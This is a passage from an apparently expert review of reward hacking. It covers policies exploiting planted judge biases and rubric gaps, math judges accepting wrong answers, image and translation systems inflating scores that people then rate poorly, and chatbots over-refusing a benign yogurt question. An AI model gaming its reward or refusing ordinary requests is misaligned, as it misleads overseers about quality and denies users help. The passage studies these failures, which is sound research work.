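The researchers also tested the six affected policies on benchmarks for the skills they had trained on.

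| Training | Instruction following (IFBench) | Medical questions (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric reward without a planted bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a fixed format | 27.3 | not exploited |
| Bonus for blessings | not exploited | 43.2 |

Policies that exploited the bias always turned out worse than cleanly trained ones, but two of the three medical policies were still slightly better than the starting model. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a language model as judge, the policy that had learned to praise itself on instruction-following tasks scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the starting model and 8.5 after clean training. The benchmark did not reveal the problem, perhaps because its judge also favors confident self-praise.

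### When the rubric is the problem

A better judge can't correct a rubric that leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* looked for such omissions by having the same three-model panel compare the starting model to the policy trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The panel made each comparison once with the question's rubric and once without it.

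On the 432 prompts where both comparisons had a majority winner, the panel preferred the trained policy 86% of the time with the rubric, but the starting model 82% of the time without it. The same judges made both comparisons, so the reversal comes from their instructions.

| Panel's rating without the rubric (1–7) | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
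| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewards a response for containing something, and only 9% for avoiding errors or other faults. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. Over training, the average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and made more factual claims, including more false ones.

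The instructions for the comparison without a rubric may exaggerate the reversal. The panel had to rate conciseness, count false claims, and prefer a short accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes. These are sensible standards for medical advice, but they penalize what the rubric had encouraged. On HealthBench questions, where the rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults, the panel preferred the starting model only 57% of the time without the rubric. The overall rating fell by 0.24 points on those questions, compared with 1.02 on the others.

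### Judges that mark mathematics

A correct answer doesn't depend on any judge's taste, so it is a more independent check than a second language model, which may share the errors of the model it is checking. But developers who have correct answers can train on them directly, so they have the least need for a learned reward. Medical advice and most other tasks that call for a rubric have no answer key, so results from mathematics apply to them only by analogy.

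Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K problems. A judge was given each problem and solution, but not the correct answer, and asked whether the solution's final answer was right. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favored "yes" over "no". The table shows some of the 12 pairings of policy and judge, with accuracy and acceptance on the same 200 held-out problems before training and after 150 steps.

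| Policy | Judge | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | OLMo-2, 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
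| 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but no pairing's average accuracy ever rose by more than 4 points, about the size of the sampling error. Most of the accepted wrong answers were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, every step was right until the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

These policies might have failed to improve under any reward, so Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 9.6. Its lack of progress under the judges was therefore due to the judges. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so its flat results under the better judges may be due more to the policy or the short training run than to the judges. Those factors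 don't explain the large declines under the weaker judges, since training on correct answers caused nothing similar.

The result also depends on how the policies produce their answers. The accuracies above come from greedy decoding. When the policies sampled their answers at random, 50 steps of training with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge raised accuracy by 13 points for the smaller policy and 23 for the larger. Training had made the policies more likely to give the answer that greedy decoding would have chosen anyway. This helps anyone who samples answers at random, but it doesn't mean that the policies had learned to solve more problems.

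Within each family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers, but judges of the same size differed between families. With the smaller policy, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge ended up accepting 89% of wrong answers during training, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge 47%. All of the judges were small and gave a verdict without first working through the problem. A current frontier model could solve nearly all of these problems and would be a far better judge, so the experiment is more informative about tasks that are hard for the judge than about school mathematics.

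### A legal test with missing answers

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted citations, legal terms and words. The reward rose throughout training, while accuracy on 320 held-out cases fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

Most of that fall came from missing answers, as the share of responses that gave a yes or no in the required form dropped from 90% to 11%. Of the 35 or so that still did, about 66% were correct, compared with 56% before training. With so few answers, though, the true rate could be from 49% to 79%. The starting model also did no better than chance overall, so it had little legal skill to lose.

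The instructions were to put the answer at the end, and the system cut off every response at 256 tokens. Because the reward favored length, responses grew from an average of 136 tokens early in training to about 250. The policy may have learned to avoid committing to an answer, or it may have hit the limit before reaching one. Sahoo and Shenk would have to repeat the test with a higher limit to tell which.

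The reward here was a formula that did not use the answer, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often learned judges fail. A judge that reads the whole response can still accept one with no answer. In Wang's mathematics experiment, the smallest judge accepted 97% of the wrong solutions that the length limit had cut off.

### Robots that choose among actions

Sometimes a system must choose an action before it can see the result, so it needs a scorer even if the result will soon be known. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a simulated robot arm. At each decision, the policy proposes n short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicts where each would lead, a formula scores the predicted safety and progress, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence.

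The researchers added one of three kinds of error to the predictions: noise in the positions of objects, an arm that responded too weakly, or an arm that responded too strongly. The robot then acted in a simulator without those errors, which showed whether it completed the task and whether it broke a safety rule. The table covers all 60 tasks and averages over the three kinds of error.

| | n = 1 | n = 75, flawed predictions | n = 75, accurate predictions |
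|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Safety rule broken | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

Selecting with a flawed scorer still helped on average. It achieved about half of the possible gain in safe completion, but only a fifth of the possible reduction in safety violations.

Khattar and colleagues also show groups of tasks where selecting from more candidates led to fewer safe completions, but they picked these groups after seeing the results. In one group of obstacle-avoidance tasks with noisy positions, going from 30 to 75 candidates raised the average predicted score from 0.182 to 0.202, while safe completions fell from 16 to 10 out of 50. In a group of tasks near simulated human hands, the same increase in candidates lowered safe completion from 82% to 70%. The predicted score also fell in this group, so it doesn't show the usual pattern of the score rising while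 quality falls.

A comparison of individual decisions helps explain the poor safety results. Khattar and colleagues took saved decisions with noisy positions and selected the best action that the scorer predicted to be safe. The selected action was actually unsafe in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 with 75 candidates. The comparison isn't quite even, because the five-candidate count excludes 268 decisions in which the scorer predicted that none of the first five candidates were safe. But these unsafe choices also became more common with more candidates under the other two kinds of error. A safety filter based on the same predictions can't remove these actions, because the scorer predicted them to be safe.

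## Text and image methods re-scored by other models

Open-ended writing and image generation have no answer key, and no simulator can measure how well an output serves the person who asked for it. So researchers who want an outside check usually score the finished outputs again with a second model. If the first score rises and the second doesn't, either the method has exploited a flaw in the first scorer or the two scorers measure different things.

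In an early version of this check, Anthropic in 2022 trained two reward models on separate parts of its preference data and optimized a policy against one of them. The two reward models agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher average scores than the held-out one. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones, and Gao and colleagues later found the same using gold scores. Both of Anthropic's reward models learned from the same labelers, whereas later studies mostly take their second scorer from a different source.

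### A reward for refusing

Users may want different balances of helpfulness and harmlessness from a chatbot. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a single chatbot whose prompt states the balance, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Two small reward models, one for each goal, score every training response, and the reward is the weighted sum of their scores. The method, called MAESTRO, trains more on the balances at which the chatbot currently scores worst.

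Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with several rivals by generating responses from each at 11 balances of helpfulness and harmlessness, then plotting the average scores for the two qualities against each other. They summarized each curve by its hypervolume, the area of the plot that the curve covers. On BeaverTails, a set of mostly harmful requests, MAESTRO scored 10.6 under the optimized reward models, compared with 9.5 for the best rival and 6.6 for Rewards-in-Context (RiC). RiC uses no reinforcement learning; it labels example responses with their reward scores and teaches the model to write a response that matches the target scores in its prompt.

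Lee and colleagues then scored the same responses with a different reward model for each goal. MAESTRO still had the best curve, while RiC's fell well inside those of the reinforcement-learning methods. They conclude that RiC had fitted the particular reward models rather than the goals behind them. But RiC already had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods in their table under the training rewards, so this is a weak example of a ranking changing. The held-out results appear only as a plot, without hypervolumes, so readers can't calculate how much of MAESTRO's lead remained.

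The re-scoring also exposed a fault that all the methods shared. On HH-RLHF, which contains many ordinary questions, policies set to put most weight on harmlessness refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The training reward model gave such refusals good scores, but the held-out reward model scored them badly. Comparing the methods with each other would not have revealed this fault because they all had it, so a ranking can hold under a second scorer even when every method in it has the same problem.

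Part of the cause may be that the two training rewards often conflict. The helpfulness and harmlessness reward models rank a pair of the starting model's responses in the same order only 26% of the time. If more useful answers usually score lower on harmlessness, refusing is an easy way to raise the harmlessness score.

Lee and colleagues treat BeaverTails as the cleaner comparison because refusing is the right response to its prompts. Relying on it is reasonable for deciding which method is better, but leaves out the prompts on which the second scorer was most informative. Refusing may not always be the right response on BeaverTails either. One prompt asks which animals a person can hunt for fun. MAESTRO lists game animals and advises checking local laws when the weights are equal, but refuses to answer when all the weight is on harmlessness.

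### More weight on the reward in ARGS

ARGS, the token-by-token method of Khanov and colleagues, won or tied 64% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 in its original test. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) varied the reward's weight in each token choice. They ran ARGS with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 HH-RLHF prompts at four weights from 0.5 to 2, and had GPT-4 compare 300 of the responses with those of the same model without ARGS.

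At the lowest weight they saw no reward hacking. At higher weights the average reward kept rising, but the share of comparisons that ARGS won or tied fell below 40%, so GPT-4 preferred the unmodified model more than 60% of the time. With 300 prompts, the sampling error is about 5 or 6 points, so chance doesn't explain the result.

Versions of ARGS that capped the reward any single token could earn got lower rewards than ordinary ARGS, but at large weights they did better under GPT-4. With the tightest cap, the researchers saw no reward hacking at any weight they tried. GPT-4 reversed the reward ranking at large weights, where the version with the highest reward came last.

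The researchers' method, Stackelberg reward shaping (SRS), replaces the cap with an S-shaped curve. For each prompt, it estimates a threshold, then gives responses above the threshold nearly the maximum reward and those below it almost none. The name comes from a game in which one player moves first. The researchers compared SRS with ordinary ARGS and two simpler ways of rescaling the reward, scoring the text with the reward model that guided it and then with another one. The first two columns of scores come from a Llama model and the last two from Qwen3-8B.

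| Reward given to ARGS | Skywork-Llama (guided the text) | Skywork-Qwen (held out) | Skywork-Qwen (guided the text) | UltraRM (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.87 | 3.20 | 3.23 | −4.58 |
| Rescaled to a fixed range | 1.84 | 3.20 | 3.24 | −4.60 |
| Divided by its spread | 0.37 | 3.09 | 3.02 | −4.60 |
| SRS | 2.04 | 3.40 | 3.33 | −4.52 |

SRS has the highest score in every column, so it kept its lead when other models re-scored the outputs, but the sizes of the differences changed. In the Llama experiment, dividing the reward by its spread lowered the score under the optimized model by 1.50 points compared with ordinary ARGS, about nine times as much as SRS raised it. Under the held-out model, the drop was 0.11 points, about half the size of SRS's gain. The lead under UltraRM is only 0.06, and the paper gives no margin of error for it. The held-out results also omit the language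 model without ARGS, so they support SRS over ARGS but don't show that ARGS itself was an improvement.

Wang and colleagues found a larger lead, 0.31, for another decoding method, which they guided with UltraRM and scored with Skywork-Llama. They think the lead was larger because those two reward models agree more. This is plausible, but 0.31 and 0.06 are on different scales, so comparing them can't test this explanation.

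Their measurements of agreement are more useful. The reward models ranked ten Qwen responses to each of 300 prompts. UltraRM and Skywork-Llama put 69% of pairs in the same order and chose the same best response for 36% of prompts. For UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen, the figures were 60% and 20%. Random choices would give 50% and 10%. If the scores followed bell curves, 60% agreement would mean a correlation of about 0.3. Selecting responses with one model in that pair would then raise the other's score by only about three tenths as much, in standard deviations. One should therefore expect a small gain under the second model even if there are no extreme errors for the method to exploit.

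Wang and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare SRS with ordinary ARGS and the two rescaled versions. On average, SRS won or tied about two thirds of comparisons. They take this as a sign that reward hacking did not cause the gains. But counting ties as successes makes the figure hard to interpret. If 30% of comparisons were ties, a 66% rate would mean 36% wins and 34% losses.

### Gains that other judges confirmed

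Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, report results for several goals at once, which allows a cross-check. In one experiment, a Llama model proposed five versions of each passage and kept the one a reward model scored highest. They ran this separately with reward models for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, and scored the finished responses for all three.

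| Reward model that chose the text | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.575 | 0.304 | 0.190 |
| Helpfulness | 0.671 | 0.405 | 0.279 |
| Honesty | 0.645 | 0.469 | 0.338 |
| Truthfulness | 0.635 | 0.439 | 0.330 |

Each score rose more than half as much when a different reward model chose the text as when its own model did. Honesty, for instance, rose by 0.165 when the honesty model chose the text and by 0.101, or 61% as much, when the helpfulness model did. The other combinations range from 63% to slightly over 100%, the highest being the gain in truthfulness when the honesty model chose. This is encouraging, but all three reward models were trained on ratings from the same dataset, so a feature that raised all three kinds of rating, such as greater length, could produce the same results.

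The researchers ran a stronger check on a different goal, making solutions to math problems more engaging. A large Qwen model had both labeled the preference data and evaluated the result, and it rated about 50% of solutions as engaging before training and 87% after. GPT-4o then judged solutions to the same 500 problems with the same instructions, and the share it rated as engaging rose from 84.2% to 96.8%.

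The two judges' results match in direction. Shen and colleagues say they also match closely in scale, but the gain was about 37 percentage points with Qwen as the judge and 12.6 with GPT-4o. Much of the difference arises because GPT-4o already accepted 84% of the solutions before training, so its acceptance rate could rise by at most 16 points. A fairer comparison assumes that both judges rate solutions on the same bell-shaped scale and differ only in how high a rating they require to call a solution "engaging." On that assumption, the solutions improved by 1.14 standard deviations from Qwen's ratings and 0.85 from GPT-4o's, so the gain with GPT-4o was about three quarters of the gain with Qwen.

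Three people also labeled solutions to 100 of the problems.

| Judge | Engaging before training | Engaging after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (original judge) | 46% | 85% |
| Person 1 | 39% | 68% |
| Person 2 | 62% | 91% |
| Person 3 | 80% | 94% |
| Majority of the three | 64% | 87% |

By the same bell-curve calculation, the majority's gain is about two thirds of Qwen's. This fraction is rough, because with 100 problems the majority's gain of 23 points could be off by about 12 points either way. The three people disagreed much more about how engaging the original solutions were than about whether training had helped. The final answers were about as accurate after training (72%) as before (71%), so the solutions didn't become more engaging by becoming less accurate.

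GPT-4o used the original judge's definition of engaging, which includes intuitive explanations and relatable examples. The check therefore shows that the solutions have more of these features, but not whether students learn more from them. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used a reward model to choose each step of the solution instead of training the policy. The gain was about 9 points by GPT-4o's scores and about 20 by Qwen's. Both judges scored this method above the starting model but below training.

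### Image generators and families of metrics

Some automatic image scorers predict which images people find attractive, and others check whether an image contains what the prompt asked for. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro against several of these scorers and tracked eight scores during training.

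One reward was HPS, a model that predicts human preferences between images. Training against it raised HPS and a separate score for aesthetics but lowered scores for matching the prompt. Training against an object detector, or against a model that checks images against their prompts, raised the optimized score but lowered HPS, aesthetics and a measure of image quality. Combining HPS with the object detector gave smaller and steadier improvements.

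Hong and colleagues regard this as direct evidence of reward hacking, but some of it could be an ordinary trade-off. A more attractive picture may contain fewer of the requested objects, so a drop in the second score doesn't mean that the rise in the first was false. PickScore is a better test of the HPS gains because, like HPS, it models human preferences between images and uses the same kind of network. It didn't rise consistently under any of the rewards. The generator trained on HPS also produced oversaturated colors and unrealistic scenes, which further suggests reward hacking.

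The results are less clear-cut when GPT-4o does the scoring. Hong and colleagues used it to score images for WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge of the world, such as what people eat at the Mid-Autumn Festival. The overall score is weighted 70% on consistency with the prompt, 20% on realism and 10% on aesthetics. The table shows the overall score for the 1-billion-parameter generator and all the scores for the 7-billion-parameter one.

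| Reward used in training | 1B: overall | 7B: consistency | 7B: realism | 7B: aesthetics | 7B: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
| Object detector | 0.329 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 | 0.469 |
| Prompt-matching model | 0.370 | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 | 0.485 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.379 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 | 0.516 |

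Every reward improved the smaller generator, including its consistency with the prompt, which HPS training had appeared to harm according to the other automatic scores. The larger generator started out much better. After HPS training, GPT-4o rated its images as more attractive but less realistic and less faithful to the prompt, and the generator's overall score fell. The effect of a reward can therefore depend on how good the generator already is.

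Even this result depends on the weights. If consistency, realism and aesthetics counted equally, the larger generator's score would rise slightly, from 0.511 before HPS training to 0.515 after it, instead of falling. Reporting a single held-out score for images requires deciding how much each of these qualities matters, and that decision can determine whether the gain still appears.

Whichever reward Hong and colleagues used, the trained generators produced distorted objects and duplicated limbs. The researchers collected 202 pairs of images in which both images had the same prompt but only one had such a defect, and checked which one each scorer preferred.

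| Scorer | Prefers the sound image | Tie | Prefers the defective image |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| Prompt-matching model | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |

HPS was hardly better than chance at scoring the image without defects higher, and the aesthetic score was higher for the defective image more often than not. If researchers trained on HPS and checked the result with the aesthetic score, both scores could rise even as more of the images had extra limbs.

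Hong and colleagues then used a vision-language model to detect visible defects and added a penalty for them to each training reward. For the larger generator trained on HPS, the penalty raised the realism score assigned by GPT-4o from 0.475 to 0.661 and the overall score from 0.451 to 0.488, now above the untrained generator's. The aesthetics score fell from 0.653 to 0.582, so a comparison on aesthetics alone would have favored the version trained without the penalty.

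### Large, legible text

Some image rewards are quite objective. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator FLUX.1 to write requested words correctly in pictures, such as the message on a billboard. A text-recognition program computed the reward by comparing the text it detected with the words in the prompt. They compared GDRO, their method, which trains on images generated and scored in advance, with a reinforcement-learning method called Flow-GRPO.

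Flow-GRPO learned to make the text very large and straight, which made it easier for the program to read but crowded out the rest of the picture. In one example, GDRO's image had the right words at a slant, and the program gave it only 0.50, even though people could read it without trouble. Flow-GRPO's version got a perfect 1.0.

To measure the damage, the researchers asked 21 people to pick the best image in each of 20 sets of four. They also scored the models' outputs with UnifiedReward, which rates images from 1 to 5. The percentages below exclude votes for a tie.

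| Model | Text-reading reward | Votes for best quality | Votes for best match to prompt | UnifiedReward: match to prompt | UnifiedReward: coherence | UnifiedReward: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 before training | 0.58 | 33% | 27% | 3.26 | 3.76 | 3.26 |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 34% | 33% | 3.28 | 3.74 | 3.24 |
| Flow-GRPO, 160 steps | 0.87 | 18% | 17% | 3.29 | 3.73 | 3.18 |
| Flow-GRPO, 400 steps | 0.95 | 8% | 10% | 3.12 | 3.71 | 3.05 |

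The model with the highest score on the optimized reward got the fewest votes for quality. GDRO and the earlier Flow-GRPO model tied on that reward, yet GDRO got nearly twice as many quality votes.

People also voted on which image had the most accurate text. They called the three trained models equal in 83% of these votes and chose FLUX.1 before training in only 2%. This is consistent with the text really improving as the reward rose from 0.58 to 0.87. The further rise to 0.95 made little visible difference.

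The 420 votes on each question cover only 20 sets of images, so they are weaker evidence than votes on 420 different sets would be. The two Flow-GRPO models may also have split the vote, since their images have the same style and people could pick only one winner. Together they got 26% of the quality votes, fewer than either of the other models. Together they also got 26% of the votes for matching the prompt, about the same as FLUX.1 before training, so the evidence that Flow-GRPO did harm is weaker on that question than on quality.

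UnifiedReward and people both rated the later Flow-GRPO model worst. UnifiedReward's coherence and style ratings also put the earlier Flow-GRPO model below GDRO and the untrained model. But it rated the earlier model best at matching the prompt, while people rated that model well below GDRO on this measure. This is another reason not to treat a second scorer's ratings as the truth, even when it detects the worst cases.

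Wang and colleagues nevertheless build a "corrected score" from UnifiedReward and use it to compare the methods:

corrected score = text-reading reward × (average UnifiedReward rating − 3) + 0.2

The formula subtracts 3 from the average ratings because they mostly fall between 3 and 4. This puts GDRO first and the later Flow-GRPO model behind even the earlier one. If the formula subtracted 1, the lowest possible rating, the later Flow-GRPO model would come first, because the differences between ratings would then be small compared with the differences in reward. The formula also multiplies by the optimized reward, so the result is not a held-out score.

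The researchers ran a second comparison with GenEval, a reward for drawing the right objects in the right colors, numbers and positions. Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score from 0.62 to 0.89, and GDRO raised it to 0.85. UnifiedReward's rating for matching the prompt also rose, from 3.30 to 3.45 for Flow-GRPO and to 3.43 for GDRO, while coherence and style declined. Wang and colleagues left this rating out of the corrected score on this task because it rose as the images lost detail. GenEval prompts describe only a few objects, so a picture can match them perfectly and still look flat and empty. But the rise may also mean that the models got better at following prompts, which was the purpose of the reward. Choosing which held-out ratings to count after seeing which way they moved makes the check much less convincing.

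## Reranking in machine translation, where people check the results

When two automatic scorers disagree about an output, only people can settle which is closer to right. Most studies that re-score text or images ask few people or none, but machine translation is an exception. Researchers in the field have spent years training neural networks to predict how people will rate a translation, as a reward model does for chatbot responses. Developers use the resulting metrics to choose among candidate translations and to filter training data. Each year, the organizers of the WMT contest (the Conference on Machine Translation) rank the same systems both by automatic metric and by professional annotators' scores.

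Several metrics recur in this work.

| Metric | What it compares | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, chrF | Translation and a human reference translation | Counts overlapping words (BLEU) or character sequences (chrF) |
| BLEURT | Translation and reference | Neural network trained on human ratings |
| COMET | Source text, translation and reference | Neural network trained on human ratings |
| CometKiwi | Source text and translation only | Neural network trained on human ratings |
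| xCOMET, MetricX | Source or reference or both, depending on the version | Neural networks trained on human ratings |

The learned metrics have a lot in common. COMET and CometKiwi start from the same language model, XLM-RoBERTa-large, and most of the learned metrics were trained on human ratings that come largely from earlier WMT contests.

### Two ways to choose a translation

Quality estimation means scoring a translation without a reference translation. In quality-estimation reranking, the system samples n translations of a sentence, scores each against the source text with a metric such as CometKiwi, and keeps the highest-scoring one. This is best-of-n with a translation metric as the reward model, so a high win rate under that same metric is no evidence that the metric is good.

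Minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR, makes it possible to select with a metric that needs a reference, even though no reference exists yet. The system again samples n translations. It then treats each of the others in turn as if it were the reference, and gives every candidate its average score against them:

score of candidate = average of metric(source, candidate, other candidate)

Suppose the system has three candidates, A, B and C, and the metric gives 0.9 for A with B, 0.6 for A with C, and 0.5 for B with C. The averages are 0.75 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.55 for C, so the system keeps A. MBR favors the translation most like the others, on the theory that a good translation will resemble many of those a good model might write. If C were an unusual but excellent translation, MBR would miss it. MBR also takes more computation, since 20 candidates require 380 comparisons, compared with 20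 scores for quality-estimation reranking.

MBR scores each candidate against the other candidates, but the evaluation uses a human reference instead. A higher score under the optimized metric is therefore not guaranteed, and is slightly less automatic than with best-of-n. The usual baseline is also harder to beat, because translation studies mostly compare against greedy decoding or beam search (which keeps several likely partial translations), and both tend to produce better translations than a random sample. Even if a metric is good at picking the better samples, the result may only match greedy decoding.

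### What happened in the contests

*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 language pairs. Twenty-eight participants submitted entries, and the organizers also collected translations from eight large language models and four online services. Annotators marked the errors in each translation and gave it an overall score. The organizers then grouped systems whose scores were too close to separate.

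Unbabel-Tower70B, from the translation company Unbabel, came first by automatic score in all 11 language pairs. Human evaluators put it in the top group in 8. That group could include several systems, so reaching it was easier than coming first, and Tower still missed it in three pairs. Tower was nonetheless the best system that any participant entered. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the organizers added, reached the top group in more pairs (9).

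The organizers think this probably happened because Tower used COMET for its MBR decoding and they used "the same metric (COMET)" for the automatic ranking. But according to *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025), the automatic ranking averaged two other metrics, MetricX and a version of CometKiwi. Tower did select its translations with COMET, so the metrics that ranked it first were formally held out, although CometKiwi is closely related to COMET. MetricX comes from a different developer.

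The contest can't show how much of Tower's human score came from reranking, because the annotators didn't rate a version of Tower without it. With greedy decoding, Tower might still have won 8 pairs, or it might have won fewer.

For the 2025 contest, the organizers released the automatic results early to help participants write their papers. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that these results may be biased toward systems that use quality-estimation reranking or MBR, and that the human ranking will replace them. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic metrics in all but one language pair, but considerably lower in the human evaluation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in the human evaluation, winning in 14 pairs.

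As in 2024, the system that the metric ranked highest was a good one. Shy-hunyuan-MT was the strongest entry in the constrained category, where developers have to publish their model's weights, and it was in that category's winning group in 10 language pairs. The 2025 result is weaker evidence about optimization than the 2024 one, because a metric can overrate a system for other reasons, and in 2024 the organizers knew which metric Tower had used for decoding.

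These two winners in two years show that a system can lead nearly every automatic ranking without leading the human one. The sample is too small to estimate how often that happens, and the contests report these cases because they are striking.

WMT (2026) announced that it would stop releasing a preliminary automatic ranking and stop using automatic scores to drop weak systems before the human evaluation. The second change matters because annotators would never see a system that the metrics had wrongly screened out, even if they would have liked its translations. The organizers planned to have people rate nearly every entry, using a contrastive evaluation and a sampling scheme that adapts as ratings come in. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the resulting findings paper under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

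Human ratings can also be unreliable. In a test by Tencent's Hunyuan team (*Hy-MT3*, 2026), ten annotators scored 651 translations from 0 to 100. When comparing two translations of the same text, annotators favored the one that translation experts had scored higher only 54.7% of the time on average. An automatic judge agreed with the experts 59.9% of the time, more often than seven of the ten annotators. The contests average ratings over many segments, which removes random disagreement. Averaging can't remove a preference that all the annotators share, but nobody in the contest selected translations by asking those annotators.

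In the same test, the ten people's scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, compared with only 3.3 for ten runs of the automatic judge. Tencent's team correctly calls the judge more stable, but ten runs of one judge are much more alike than ten different people. This stability doesn't show that the judge is accurate, because a judge that made the same mistake every time would also give consistent scores.

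### Scores that rise together

Pombal and colleagues use the term "metric interference" for the problem that arises when developers use the same metric, or related ones, both to produce translations and to evaluate them. Some of these researchers work at Unbabel, so they were partly examining their own company's system.

In their main experiment, they used a 7-billion-parameter Tower model to translate the English-to-Chinese test set from WMT's 2023 contest, sampling 20 candidates for each passage. They applied MBR with one metric at a time, then scored the results with all the metrics. Higher scores are better except on MetricX, which estimates the amount of error.

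| Scored by | Greedy decoding | MBR with COMET | MBR with BLEURT | MBR with chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 | 87.06 | 87.15 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 | 74.33 | 72.78 |
| CometKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 | 81.65 | 81.16 |
| xCOMET (with reference) | 87.27 | 87.95 | 87.61 | 86.76 |
| MetricX (with reference) | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 | 38.91 | 43.45 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 | 39.14 | 43.97 |

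Selecting translations with COMET raised their COMET score by 1.16 points. If one ordinary system led another by that much, there would be a better than 90% chance that people also ranked it higher. But selecting with COMET also lowered chrF by 3.5 points and BLEU by 4.3.

The drop in chrF does not show that the translations got worse, because overlap metrics reward wording that matches the reference, and a translation can be worded differently and be just as good. These metrics are about as independent of COMET as an automatic scorer could be, but they measure quality poorly. The neural metrics measure it better but are less independent, so no metric in the table is both independent of COMET and a good measure of quality.

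COMET and BLEURT disagreed about each other's selections only in English-to-Chinese, so their disagreement is limited evidence that they are independent. In the other three translation directions that Pombal and colleagues tested, every pair of neural metrics agreed that MBR with either metric had helped.

The table also gives some idea of how much a metric's scores are inflated when a related metric selects the translations. The COMET and BLEURT selections scored about equally well on MetricX (1.30 and 1.29). CometKiwi and xCOMET, which are related to COMET, rose by 0.72 and 0.68 points when COMET selected the translations, but by only 0.42 and 0.34 when BLEURT did. If the two sets of translations are equally good, as MetricX indicates, roughly half of the gain in CometKiwi and xCOMET scores under COMET's selection came from a bias toward COMET's choices. MetricX may have biases of its own,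 so I wouldn't rely on the exact fraction.

Pombal and colleagues also looked at individual passages, because averages don't show where the inflation comes from. As a baseline, they compared greedy translations from a 70-billion-parameter Tower model with those from the 7-billion-parameter one, an improvement that didn't involve any metric. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of passages. When the improvement came from MBR with COMET, they agreed on about 63%, but on roughly a third of passages COMET rose while chrF fell. COMET also tended to rise where chrF didn't change. MBR with BLEURT, which doesn't use COMET, made COMET's scores diverge from chrF's in the same way, but to a lesser extent.

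They found the same distortion when they compared COMET scores with human scores. Using English-to-Chinese results from the 2024 contest, they compared GPT-4 and the COMET-reranked Tower with four systems that hadn't used COMET. For the same difference in human score, Tower's lead in COMET score was larger than GPT-4's.

Filtering training data with a metric did much less damage. Pombal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 80,000 examples chosen from a pool of 10 million, either at random or by one of three reference-free metrics.

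| Training data chosen by | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 24.36 |
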